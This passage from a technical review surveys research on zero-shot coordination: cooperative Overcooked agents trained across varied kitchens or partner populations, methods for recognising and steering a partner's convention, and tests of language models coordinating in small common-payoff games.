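In the human study, 40 people played one-minute games in the five original Overcooked kitchens without knowing which agent they were playing with. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivered soup, and people gave it the highest ratings for smooth collaboration.

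### Self-play in many kitchens

A different approach keeps the partner the same and varies the kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents entirely in self-play, but in a new kitchen each episode. Their program starts from the walls of one of the five original layouts, scatters the onions, plates, pots and serving areas, and rotates the result, while making sure that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers excluded the original five from training.

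Jha and colleagues argue that self-play can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners if the kitchen changes during training, a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). The opposing view is that once two copies of an agent find a convention that works, neither has a reason to explore others. Jha and colleagues argue that an agent trained in one kitchen learns a fixed sequence, such as going to the third square from the left and interacting, which fails when the kitchen changes. An agent trained in changing kitchens therefore has to learn what the task requires, and it might also learn general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way.

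They first tested this in a small game where two agents score only by standing on different goal squares. In the test version, the goals are equally far from both agents, so nothing determines which agent should take which goal. The CEC agents trained on random starting positions and goals that did not include the test version. With unfamiliar partners, they earned 0.931 of the maximum score. An agent that always responded perfectly would have earned only 0.955, because reaching a goal takes a few steps. Ordinary self-play and FCP agents did worse, even though they had trained on the test version.

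In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues compared CEC with self-play, FCP and E3T. E3T is a 2023 method in which an agent practices with a copy of itself that sometimes moves at random, while learning to predict its partner's actions. CEC had the highest average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, even though the other methods had trained in each of them. The researchers also generated 100 new kitchens, and FCP and E3T scored zero in all of them. This might be expected, since each of their agents had practiced in only one kitchen.

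Good cross-play scores could again mean that every CEC run had learned the same convention, such as walking clockwise. The researchers therefore also paired agents from different methods. They treated the table of scores as a game in which players choose a training method, and calculated which methods would spread if successful choices became more common. In this calculation, players moved toward CEC or toward a version of it with extra practice in the test kitchen.

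Eighty people then played 200-timestep games with each agent, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T. Participants nevertheless rated CEC above both across seven questions about cooperation. It collided with people least often, and they found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts more to a person can score lower when that person's strategy is poor. E3T was also trained in the test kitchens, while CEC was not. The study did not include an E3T agent trained in many kitchens, so it cannot show how much of E3T's higher score came from familiarity with the map.

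CEC's agents could still have formed conventions despite the method's success. New kitchens also expose an agent to many more states, and Gessler and colleagues found that broader state coverage alone can raise cross-play scores.

### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* gives a clearer example of what CEC does not fix. In its foraging game, two agents earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals, whose positions vary between maps. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals were in new positions. CEC agents handled new positions but scored much lower when they also had a new partner.

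A convention could survive training on varied maps. "Meet at the upper goal" and "meet at the lower goal" both work on almost every map, so varying the map does not favor either rule, and different training runs can settle on different ones.

Agents trained in varied kitchens also seem to learn conflicting conventions. In the study, several CEC agents that had each trained in thousands of kitchens were tested in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion. Some preferred to go up, which leads clockwise around the ring, and others preferred to go right, which leads counterclockwise.

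Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP) uses this disagreement for training. The researchers train six CEC agents and save early, middle and late copies of each, as in FCP. A new cooperator then trains with these copies in varied kitchens. In the foraging game with new goals and new partners, CEC earned about half as much as CECP.

Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, without much success. CECP also trains the cooperator to predict the next state of the kitchen. To predict this well, the cooperator has to anticipate what its partner will do. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

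The trained cooperator also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the cooperator is carrying an onion. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the right-hand pot, which is nearer, and leaves the partner to fill the upper pot. With a beginner, it is more likely to fill the upper pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

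In the human study, the researchers assigned each of 73 people to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents in random order. The agents were FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC, CECP and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

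FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained in the kitchens used for the test, while CEC and CECP had not. This makes CECP's lead more impressive, but it took far more training. Each agent trains for three billion timesteps, so six partners and a cooperator need about 21 billion. State blocking uses 30 million timesteps but has to be retrained for every kitchen.

CECP's partner population scored 0.30 on a scale that measures how differently partners act in the same situations, about the same as FCP's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43. CECP still did better than CoMeDi, so this kind of variety is evidently not enough to predict which cooperator will do best.

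### How the methods compare

Several 2026 studies test the older methods alongside new ones. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used Burrito, another cooking game, and limited each agent's view to a seven-by-seven window around itself. Their method, PIP, generates partners as GAMMA does and also estimates where a hidden partner is and what it will do next.

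The table gives average scores for the methods covered here. We calculated the averages over kitchens for the last two rows. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Test partners | Average scores, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Teiletche and colleagues | Four scripted cooks in one Overcooked kitchen | PopGen 121, CoMeDi 86, self-play population 63, FCP 41, MEP 34 |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | Agents from other seeds of the same method, in four Overcooked kitchens | State blocking 225, FCP 160, GAMMA 132, CEC 132, MEP 119, E3T 102, self-play 68 |
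| Yang and colleagues | Twelve agents with altered preferences, in four Burrito kitchens | PIP 120, GOAT 81, GAMMA 72, FCP 67, MEP 61, E3T 37 |

In every row, the highest-scoring method is the new one that the researchers developed themselves. The order of the older methods is more informative, because the researchers had less reason to favor one over another. FCP, the oldest of the population methods here, scores higher than MEP in all three rows, so MEP's bonus for variety gave it no advantage over FCP in these tests. GAMMA scores lower than FCP with agents from other seeds but slightly higher with partners who have altered preferences. None of these studies includes LIPO or HSP.

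The ranking also depends on details of the protocol. CEC outscored FCP in Jha and colleagues' cross-play tests but fell behind it in three of the four kitchens in the state-blocking study. Jha and colleagues trained every method for three billion timesteps. In the state-blocking study, CEC trained for the same number, but FCP trained for only 30 million and GAMMA for 100 million. Extra training therefore doesn't explain FCP's lead, although long training in a single kitchen might make its agents too specialized. The state-blocking researchers also tuned their own method separately for each environment.

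E3T's ranking varied widely with the type of partner. It scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' study, but near the bottom with trained agents in the two 2026 studies that included it. Yang and colleagues' own test with people included only generated-partner methods. Each of the 66 participants played the restricted-view Burrito game with GAMMA, GOAT and PIP. Participants scored highest with PIP and most often ranked it first.

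Some of these differences make sense in light of what each method assumes about a new partner.

| Method | The partner it prepares for |
|---|---|
| FCP | A self-play agent at some stage of learning |
| MEP | An agent whose actions differ from those of other agents |
| LIPO and CoMeDi | A competent player whose convention clashes with others |
| HSP | A player with unusual preferences |
| GAMMA and GOAT | A player similar to those in the recordings |
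| PopGen | A player whose style a language model can describe |
| State blocking | A competent player who avoids certain situations |
| CEC | A player whose habits make sense in many kitchens |
| CECP | An agent at some stage of learning to cook in many kitchens |

A person can fit several of these descriptions or none. A beginner plays more like an early copy in FCP than like one of CoMeDi's competent partners. Those partners are closer to a skilled player who insists on walking clockwise. A study that recruits mostly beginners may therefore favor different methods from one that recruits experienced players.

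State blocking and CECP have the strongest results with human partners among the Overcooked methods covered here, but no study has compared them directly. A fair comparison would need to include a kitchen where the state-blocking agent had trained, since familiarity would give it an advantage there, and a kitchen new to both agents, which is the setting CECP was designed for.

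## Recognising a partner's convention and steering toward a better one

An agent that has practiced with many kinds of partner still has to work out which kind it is playing with. In the matching game, a fixed partner's first action is enough to tell. In an Overcooked kitchen, the agent may need to watch for a while to learn whether the other cook will serve the soup or leave it to someone else. If the partner can change its habits, the agent must also decide whether to follow the convention it has recognized or steer the partner toward a better one, if one exists.

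### Separating the task from the partner

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, start from the fact that a new partner changes only part of what a player needs to know. Their example is a game in which two players each pull one of four levers, and score 1 if both pull the same good lever. In situation A, only lever 1 is good, so the players can tell from the rules which lever to pull. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 are both good, so the players need a convention for choosing between them.

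Their agent's neural network has one task module, which it uses with everybody, and a separate partner module for each training partner. Each module assigns a probability to every action. The agent multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_i(a|s) ∝ g(a|s) × p_i(a|z)

Here g is the task module, p_i is the module for partner i, s is the situation, and z is a summary of s that the task module passes on. Suppose that in situation B the task module gives levers 2 and 4 a probability of 50% each, and the partner module gives them 60% and 20%. The products are 0.3 and 0.1, so the agent pulls lever 2 three times in four. In situation A, the task module gives lever 1 nearly 100%, so the partner module makes almost no difference.

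Training alone would not produce this division, since each partner module could learn the whole game separately. The researchers therefore add a penalty whenever the task module's probabilities differ from the average of the agent's policies across all its training partners. If half of the partners use lever 2 in situation B and half use lever 4, the average gives each lever a 50% probability. If every partner does the same thing, the average favours a single action.

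When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the task module, starts a new partner module, and trains both. It already pulls lever 1 in situation A and has only two levers to choose between in situation B. This is fast learning rather than zero-shot coordination, because the agent needs practice with the new partner and someone has to tell it which partner it is playing with.

Shih and colleagues tested the method on a larger lever game, a version of Hanabi with one color and five ranks, and a block puzzle. In the puzzle, two players take turns rebuilding a pattern of one red and one blue block, but only the player who moves the red block can see the pattern. That player has to place the red block and also use it to hint where the blue one goes. Agents with the averaging penalty generally adapted to new partners faster than the comparison agents, which included one with a single network for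 all partners and one with separate modules but no penalty.

The researchers also tested whether people carry a convention from one task to the next. They recruited 23 pairs, who had five tries at a lever game with three situations and then played a new version together. Two situations in the new version had two good levers each. The pairs coordinated on their first try much more often in the situation that had kept its good levers from the earlier game. They had done less well with those levers when they first played with them, so the levers were not an obvious choice.

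The theory behind the method assumes that a partner's choices in different situations are independent. This assumption suits the lever game but not a kitchen, where habits tend to be related. A cook who leaves onions on the middle counter probably expects somebody to collect them, and an agent that recognizes the habit can plan for that expectation.

### Choosing a response during play

Ni and colleagues use such links to recognize a partner within one game. They argue that training a single best response to a large population often produces an agent that does moderately well with every partner without adapting to any of them, because a single strategy is easier to learn than several strategies and a way of choosing among them.

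One demonstration uses a signaling game that lasts 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, earning 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. He then learns the true number. Each pair of agents that trains together invents its own code.

As an illustrative calculation, suppose each Alice uses a different letter for each number and all such codes are equally common. A Bob who doesn't keep track of the code can do no better than pass every time, since a guess would lose half a point on average. A Bob who passes only on letters he can't yet decode passes about three times, works out the fourth letter by elimination, and scores about 13 out of 16. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, the single best response did about as well as their method when trained with only a few Alices, but fell behind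 as the number of Alices grew.

Their method, Theory-of-Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), works as follows:

1. Train a population of pairs and measure how similar any two pairs are by dividing their total cross-play score by their total self-play score.
2. Group similar pairs, letting the algorithm choose the number of groups, and train a separate best response for each group.
3. For each group, train a network to predict a partner's next task, such as taking an onion from the pile, as if the partner belonged to that group. Train one more network on all the groups together.
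4. During play, add up how far each group's predictions have differed from the general network's, and use the best response for the closest group. Repeat this at every timestep.

If two pairs each score 200 in self-play, and swapping partners gives teams that score 180 and 160, the pairs' similarity is (180 + 160)/(200 + 200), or 0.85. In a large open kitchen, the algorithm sorted ten pairs into three groups.

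The researchers tested TBS in seven Overcooked layouts with ten unfamiliar agents trained with randomly altered rewards. TBS matched or beat the single best response in six layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could not. Its average scaled reward across the seven layouts stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 when the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance at two to five. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the training population grew from 5 to 75 agents, but TBS improved more.

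Some of this advantage may come from extra training, because TBS trains several best responses and the other method trains only one. Choosing the same action as the unfamiliar agent's own training partner more often did not guarantee a higher score. An existing method that also switches among specialists did so more often than TBS, but had a lower average score.

TBS generally did better when it used all the evidence since the start of the game than when it used only recent steps. This makes sense for test partners that keep the same policy throughout. If a person changed approach halfway, the early evidence would be misleading.

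### Keeping up with a partner who changes

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which is designed for such changes. It uses the same kind of partner generator as GAMMA, but groups the vectors describing the recorded players into clusters that each represent a style of play. The cooperator trains with partners generated from one cluster at a time and receives the cluster's label, which shifts the probabilities of its actions.

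In a real game, nobody supplies the label. TALENTS therefore gives each cluster a weight and updates it after every action the partner takes. If a cluster's model had given that action a probability of p, the new weight is

w ← w × p^η

where η controls how fast the weights change. The agent rescales the K weights to add up to 1 and then shares out a small fraction, α, equally among them:

w ← (1 − α)w + α/K

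It plays the response for the cluster with the highest weight.

The sharing step matters when the partner changes style. Suppose there are two clusters, η is 1, and the correct cluster always gives the partner's action a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.2. Without sharing, each action triples the correct cluster's weight relative to the other's. If the partner switches after 50 actions, the agent needs 51 more before it favours the newly correct cluster, because it must first reverse the effect of the previous 50. With sharing at α = 0.05, the losing cluster's weight never falls below 0.025, and the agent favours the newly correct cluster after three actions.

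To test this, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step did not adapt to the new partner and scored lower in the second half.

The experiments used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. The test partners were 12 agents with altered preferences. The table gives average scores when all three methods built on the same type of training population.

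| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS and the single best response scored almost the same in the ring kitchen. When the methods instead built on FCP agents, which resemble the test partners less, TALENTS scored 596 in the ring and the single best response only 289. Recognition therefore added little in that kitchen when the training partners were suitable. In the open and hallway kitchens, TALENTS kept a large lead with either population.

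In Forced Coordination, the single best response scored highest with every training population. The map already fixes who does what, so an agent has less to recognize about its partner. The researchers also suggest that TALENTS learned the basic task less well there because it trained with many generated partners too unskilled for the team to earn much reward.

They then recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with each agent on one of three maps. They slowed all the agents to match people, who take three or four actions a second in a game designed for ten. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either other agent. People also rated it above the single best response for trust and how smoothly the team worked.

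The TALENTS paper acknowledges that its agent can generalize only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data. It also claims that when a partner's strategy is truly new, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows. But the agent weights each cluster by how well it predicts the partner's actions, and good predictions don't guarantee a certain number of soups.

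### Why followers do not lead

An earlier paper on TALENTS, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), suggests that in future work agents could influence their teammates toward better strategies as well as adapt to them. Training with fixed partners gives an agent no reason to learn to influence them.

Suppose in the eight-action game, matching on action 3 earns 0.5 points and matching on action 7 earns 1. An agent trains with a partner that always plays 3. Each time the agent plays 7, it gives up the 0.5 points it would have earned by matching, and the partner never switches, so the agent learns to play 3. Later it meets a partner that opens with 3 but is willing to switch to 7. The agent still plays 3 for all 20 rounds, and the pair earns 10 points instead of nearly 20.

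Sriraman and colleagues describe fixed training partners as leaders and the agents that train with them as followers. A follower accepts its partner's convention, however poor, because none of its training partners could switch to another. It may have learned all eight conventions perfectly and still be unable to find out which ones its partner can use.

Two followers can also fail to settle on a convention, like the two copiers in the matching game. Sriraman and colleagues found a similar deadlock in Task-Relay, a game they designed in which two agents build an object in one of five ways. Only the agent holding the object can work on it, and changing tools takes time, so the other agent should get the next tool ready meanwhile. Followers kept making moves that didn't commit them to any of the five ways, each waiting for the other to choose one.

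Some training methods score much lower with adaptive partners than with fixed ones. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, each responding to a mixture of the levels below. When all five ways earned the same reward, it scored 88 out of 100 with fixed partners and 9 with adaptive ones. MEP fell from 79 to 18, while FCP fell only from 90 to 83. FCP's practice with half-trained partners may have taught it to act when a partner hesitated, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

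### When probing pays

An agent can find out whether its partner will switch by playing the better action for a few rounds, which Sriraman and colleagues call probing, but this causes a run of mismatches. Suppose 20 rounds remain, and each round yields a reward of 0.5 under the current convention, 1 under a better one, and 0 for a mismatch. Probing takes three rounds, after which the partner either has switched or never will.

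- If the agent stays with the current convention, the pair earns 20 × 0.5 = 10 points.
- If it probes and the partner switches, the pair earns 17 × 1 = 17.
- If it probes and the partner doesn't switch, the agent goes back and the pair earns 17 × 0.5 = 8.5.

With a probability p that the partner can switch, probing earns 8.5 + 8.5p on average. This is more than 10 if p is above 1.5/8.5, or about 18%. In general, with n rounds left, k rounds of probing, a current payoff of l and a better payoff of h, probing is worthwhile if

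p > kl / [(n − k)(h − l)]

| Rounds left | Rounds of probing | Current payoff | Better payoff | Probing pays if the chance of a switch exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 43% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 88% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3% |

An agent should therefore probe early, and longest when the current convention is poor. It should leave a nearly optimal convention alone unless it is very confident that the partner will follow. The calculation assumes that a partner who doesn't switch keeps playing the old convention. If the partner had instead started copying the agent's moves, the pair could lose extra rounds while both tried to return to the old convention.

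### How ConventionPlay trains an agent to lead

An agent could learn this trade-off through trial and error if some of its training partners switched and others did not. Sriraman and colleagues' method, ConventionPlay, supplies such partners in three stages:

1. Train many agents in self-play (40 for the matrix game) and use their cross-play matrix to group them by convention.
2. Create adaptive partners with limited repertoires. For each one, choose at least two of the conventions but not all of them, collect an equal number of agents from each, and train a best response to that set.
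3. Train the final agent as a best response to the fixed agents and the limited ones together.

Eight conventions give 28 possible repertoires of two and 56 of three. The method uses the smallest repertoires first, then larger ones until it has made enough partners. Adding partners helped considerably up to a moderate number and less after that.

The limits on adaptive partners' repertoires are essential. If every adaptive partner could follow all eight conventions, the final agent would only need to tell fixed partners from adaptive ones, and could insist on the best convention with every adaptive partner. A partner that can follow only conventions 3 and 5 will never follow the agent to 7, so the agent has to try 7, give up, and try another. Its only reward is the team's ordinary score, with no bonus for influencing its partner, so it learns to probe only as far as probing raises the score.

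The final agent's network has a memory, which the agent needs to interpret a partner's reactions. Part of the network is also trained to predict which partner the agent is playing with.

In a version of the method they presented in May 2026, Sriraman and colleagues had instead built the limited partners by sampling training agents whose self-play scores were no higher than a chosen limit. Such sampling cannot separate conventions that earn the same score, such as "always 3" and "always 7" in the ordinary matching game, whereas grouping agents by their cross-play results does separate them.

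### Results with fixed and adaptive partners

The main matrix game has eight actions and 20 rounds, and each agent sees its partner's last three actions. In the version with unequal payoffs, matching on each action earns a different score. Sriraman and colleagues tested the agents with fixed partners, adaptive partners trained to follow limited repertoires, and hand-coded adaptive partners. The maximum score for any pair is 100, but no agent could average close to that because many partners' repertoires contain only poorer conventions.

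| Method | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-coded adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| FCP | 37.4 | 24.0 | 14.9 |
| SyKLRBR | 37.2 | 25.7 | 15.4 |
| LIPO | 33.9 | 33.5 | 14.4 |
| MEP | 30.3 | 46.3 | 14.3 |
| CoMeDi | 29.0 | 48.1 | 8.7 |

With trained adaptive partners, ConventionPlay scored more than twice as high as FCP and 4.5 points higher than CoMeDi, the best of the earlier methods. CoMeDi and MEP did worst with fixed partners, so they may have done well with adaptive ones partly by sticking to their own preferred actions until the partner followed. ConventionPlay led adaptive partners and scored higher than both with fixed ones.

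ConventionPlay's small loss with fixed partners comes from probing. When the partner always played the lowest-paying action, most of the other agents matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay kept trying other actions for three to six rounds. In tests with partners who could adapt only for a certain number of rounds before committing to an action, ConventionPlay's lead grew as that number increased.

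The difference between 36.6 and 37.4 understates how much probing reduces the score with some partners. The researchers also divided each score by the best score possible with that partner. By this measure, FCP averaged 95% with fixed partners and ConventionPlay 86%. Losing six of 20 rounds takes away a large share of what a pair can earn, but it barely changes the average number of points if the partner's only convention earns very few.

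Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many partners can switch. With the average scores in the table, ConventionPlay would beat FCP overall if more than about 3% of partners were like the trained adaptive ones and the rest were fixed. If the adaptive partners were like the hand-coded ones, the figure would be about 27%. (We calculated both percentages from the reported scores.)

The hand-coded partners are harder to lead because each plays only two actions. It repeats one until the agent plays the other, then switches to that one for the rest of the game. An agent that tried the seven alternatives in random order would need four rounds on average to find the right one, and that action might score lower than the one the partner started with. ConventionPlay beat FCP by only 2.4 points with these partners, compared with 28.6 points with the trained partners. The trained partners had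 learned by the same procedure as ConventionPlay's own training partners, though from separate fixed agents, so that test suits the method better.

When all conventions in the matrix game have equal payoffs, ConventionPlay outperforms the other methods with trained adaptive partners but not with hand-coded ones. With the adaptive partners, it scored about 86, while the other methods scored between 60 and 72. Partners still have to arrive at the same action, and two followers may take many rounds to do so. With the hand-coded partners, who keep to one action until something changes, ConventionPlay scored 93 and the best of the other methods 94. Sriraman and colleagues write that all the methods perform equally well when payoffs are equal, since any shared convention is then as good as another, but their matrix game results support this only for the hand-coded partners.

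ConventionPlay also does better in the other two games when payoffs are unequal. In one, two agents have to meet at one of six landmarks with different payoffs. ConventionPlay scored 66 with trained adaptive partners, compared with 54 for FCP, and was slightly ahead with fixed partners too. In Task-Relay, it scored 54 and FCP scored 14, although FCP's results varied enormously between training runs.

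### Two leaders, and people

An agent that leads may be paired with another agent that leads. The earlier version of ConventionPlay tested this by pairing its agent with a copy of itself. In the matrix game with unequal payoffs, the two copies achieved 60% of the best possible return, compared with 79% for two FCP agents and 92% for two SyKLRBR agents. The copies may have spent rounds probing each other, but they did slightly better than the other methods in the landmark game with unequal payoffs. The later tests covered only fixed partners and followers.

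Sriraman and colleagues did not test ConventionPlay in Overcooked or with people. Probing would be harder to interpret in Overcooked. In Coordination Ring, an agent could invite its partner to walk clockwise by walking that way itself, but the two would block each other until the partner turned round. A partner who then stepped aside might be accepting the new direction or just letting the agent pass. Carroll and colleagues' participants gave way to self-play agents that kept pushing forward, even though those agents were not trying to teach them anything.

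People may also need longer to switch than the agent waits. In Weber and Camerer's merged groups, people took several rounds to learn a new partner's names for the pictures, even though they could talk to each other. An agent that gave up after six silent rounds could mistake a slow learner for someone who will never switch.

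## Language models as partners in matrix games and in Overcooked

A language model can play a coordination game it has never practiced, because it can read the rules. It was trained on a huge amount of text by and about people, so it may already favor certain conventions. If other models and people favor the same ones, it could match a new partner in the first round, before either can adapt.

### From prompt to action

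Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models from several companies in small common-payoff games, with two widely used set-ups. In one, a text agent chooses one action at a time. Its prompt contains the rules and payoffs, its role, what it has observed and a list of legal actions. The model writes out its reasoning, then names an action in a fixed format, which a program reads and carries out. In the other, a code agent reads only the rules and writes a program that plays both roles. The researchers can pair the part that plays one role with the part that plays the other role in a separately written program.

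Neither set-up trains the model. A text agent has a record of earlier rounds only because the researchers copy them into its next prompt, and a code agent's program adapts to its partner only if the model wrote it to do so. In the prompts, the researchers explained cross-play and asked for a high cross-play score, so preparing only for copies of the same model would not have served the stated goal.

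### Recent models and the light switch

In this version of the Cat-Dog game, Alice can signal to Bob with the light or remove the wall between them so that he can see the animal. Removing the wall earns the pair a safe 5 points, compared with 10 if Bob reads the light correctly and −10 if he misreads it. Either player can also give up, for 1 point if Alice does it and 0.5 if Bob does.

The table shows how often three models released in 2026 removed the wall when they played Alice. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

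| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The rest of the time, they relied on the light. More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model than GPT-5.6 Sol, removed the wall about 75% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B removed it more than 95% of the time. More reasoning made these three models more cautious, but GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist.

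Using the light is a mistake only if the partner interprets it differently. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognized that neither code was better. It still chose "light on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as a warning and guessed "dog".

The researchers also paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. By our average of the reported scores, a model earned 4.5 points with its own copy and 2.9 with a different model, both below the safe 5. Each combination played only five games, so the difference between the two averages could be due to chance.

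### Do models share conventions?

Two copies of one model have the same training data, so they should be the easiest pair to match. The code agents give the clearest test of this. Each of five models wrote six programs for the Cat-Dog game, and the table gives their average scores.

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
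| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 evidently have stable preferences, since programs written by the same model almost always coordinated with each other. But these two models did worst when paired with programs by other models. A tester who compared only separate runs of Gemini 3 Pro would find no gap between self-play and cross-play, as with the training method whose agents all learn "always 3". Claude's programs mostly failed to coordinate with one another, so identical training data does not guarantee a match. The middle column is based on only three pairs per model.

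Telling the text agents that their partner was a copy of themselves didn't help. With this in the prompt, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from 75%. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal GPT-5.2 had seen.

Models from different companies agree on a code when one stands out. In one small card game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by playing A or C. A correctly read signal earns up to 10 points, while playing B earns a safe 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 together because they independently matched the letters to the numbers in order, with A for 1 and C for 2. Trained agents that ignore the labels would take the safe 8. However, text agents averaged only 7.8 to 7.9, even when paired with copies of themselves.

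The Cat-Dog game has more than one natural order. Some programs put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit bulb means "cat". Others treat off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb means "cat". Hayler and colleagues add that alphabetical order depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

A code that stands out can also draw players away from a better one. In another version of the card game, the payoffs favor using A for 2 and C for 1. Programs averaged 9.5 when paired with themselves but 6.5 when paired with programs written by other models, because some used the code that the payoffs favored and others followed alphabetical order. Gilbert's objection to salience applies here, since a player who notices that a code stands out still needs a reason to think the partner will use it.

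There is less evidence on whether language models share people's conventions. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from their own hand to help a partner work out which of the partner's cards is the target. If no card resembles the target, people tend to show one that doesn't resemble the partner's other cards either, and the partner finds the answer by elimination. Text agents used the same kinds of reasoning and scored about as well as people had in earlier research. But the models played with other models, and players can work out the hints in this game by reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about arbitrary choices, such as which way to walk around a kitchen.

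### Learning a partner's code

Players can learn each other's signaling code over several rounds, so a high total score doesn't show whether they shared a code at the start. Hayler and colleagues had models play a ten-round version of the signaling game, in which Alice shows Bob a square or a circle to tell him which of two levers is correct. A perfect score is 100, and giving up points to reveal the answer every round earns 50. When each model played with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7.

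In a harder version, Alice presses a button marked "apple" or "banana", and a hidden random rule, fixed for the whole game, decides which button shows Bob the square and which shows him the circle. The players can't know the rule from shared training data, so they have to learn it from the results. Grok still averaged 82.0 and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.0.

This is good evidence that text agents can form a convention during play, at least with a copy of themselves. Judging by the scores, the shared labels added roughly 14 points for Grok and 6 for GPT-5.2. Much of this difference could come from the first round. As an illustration, if Bob declines to guess in that round, learns the right answer and then uses the code nine times, the pair earns 90.5 points.

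Another of their games is close to the repeated matching game, with five levers and ten rounds. Each player sees the levers numbered in a different random order, so they cannot coordinate by both choosing lever 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2 matches with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1. Players who chose at random would average 2. If players can see each other's choices, those using wait-or-move would average 8.4 and those using loop avoidance 8.7. These benchmarks are illustrative calculations. The models therefore adapted, but less efficiently than players following a simple rule would.

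Among the code agents, Claude Opus 4.5's programs had an odd result, averaging 2.3 with themselves but 9.2 when paired with each other. In this game, two copiers or two fixed partners would average 2, while a copier and a fixed partner would average 9.2. The scores would make sense if some of Claude's programs kept the same lever in both roles and others copied in both roles, because a program would then meet a suitable partner only in cross-play. With only three pairs, this could have happened by luck.

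### Telling models to avoid arbitrary codes

Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers could give all their models the same short instructions, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Their handwritten version tells the model to avoid signaling codes that could be replaced by equivalent ones and divisions of roles that could be reversed. With these instructions, every combination of the four models earned exactly 5 points in the Cat-Dog game. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games did not produce this result.

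The instructions work much like Other-Play and have a similar drawback. In the ten-round signaling game, both text agents fell to 50 points because they gave up points to reveal the answer every time, when they could have learned a code. Developers would also have to agree on the wording beforehand. Zero-shot coordination allows agreement on general principles, but that agreement would not bind a human partner or an agent whose developer had never heard of it.

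### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

Research on older models focused on the Battle of the Sexes, a game with a conflict of interest. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used these payoffs, with the player's points first.

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
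|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The players earn different amounts when they match, so this is not a common-payoff game, and a player may insist on football out of self-interest rather than because of a failure to coordinate. The game is still relevant to conventions because both players get nothing when they mismatch and people often solve it by taking turns. Turn-taking works only if both players do it and agree on whose turn it is. Over ten rounds, players who take turns earn 85 points each. If both always choose football, they earn the same combined total, but it is split 100 to 70.

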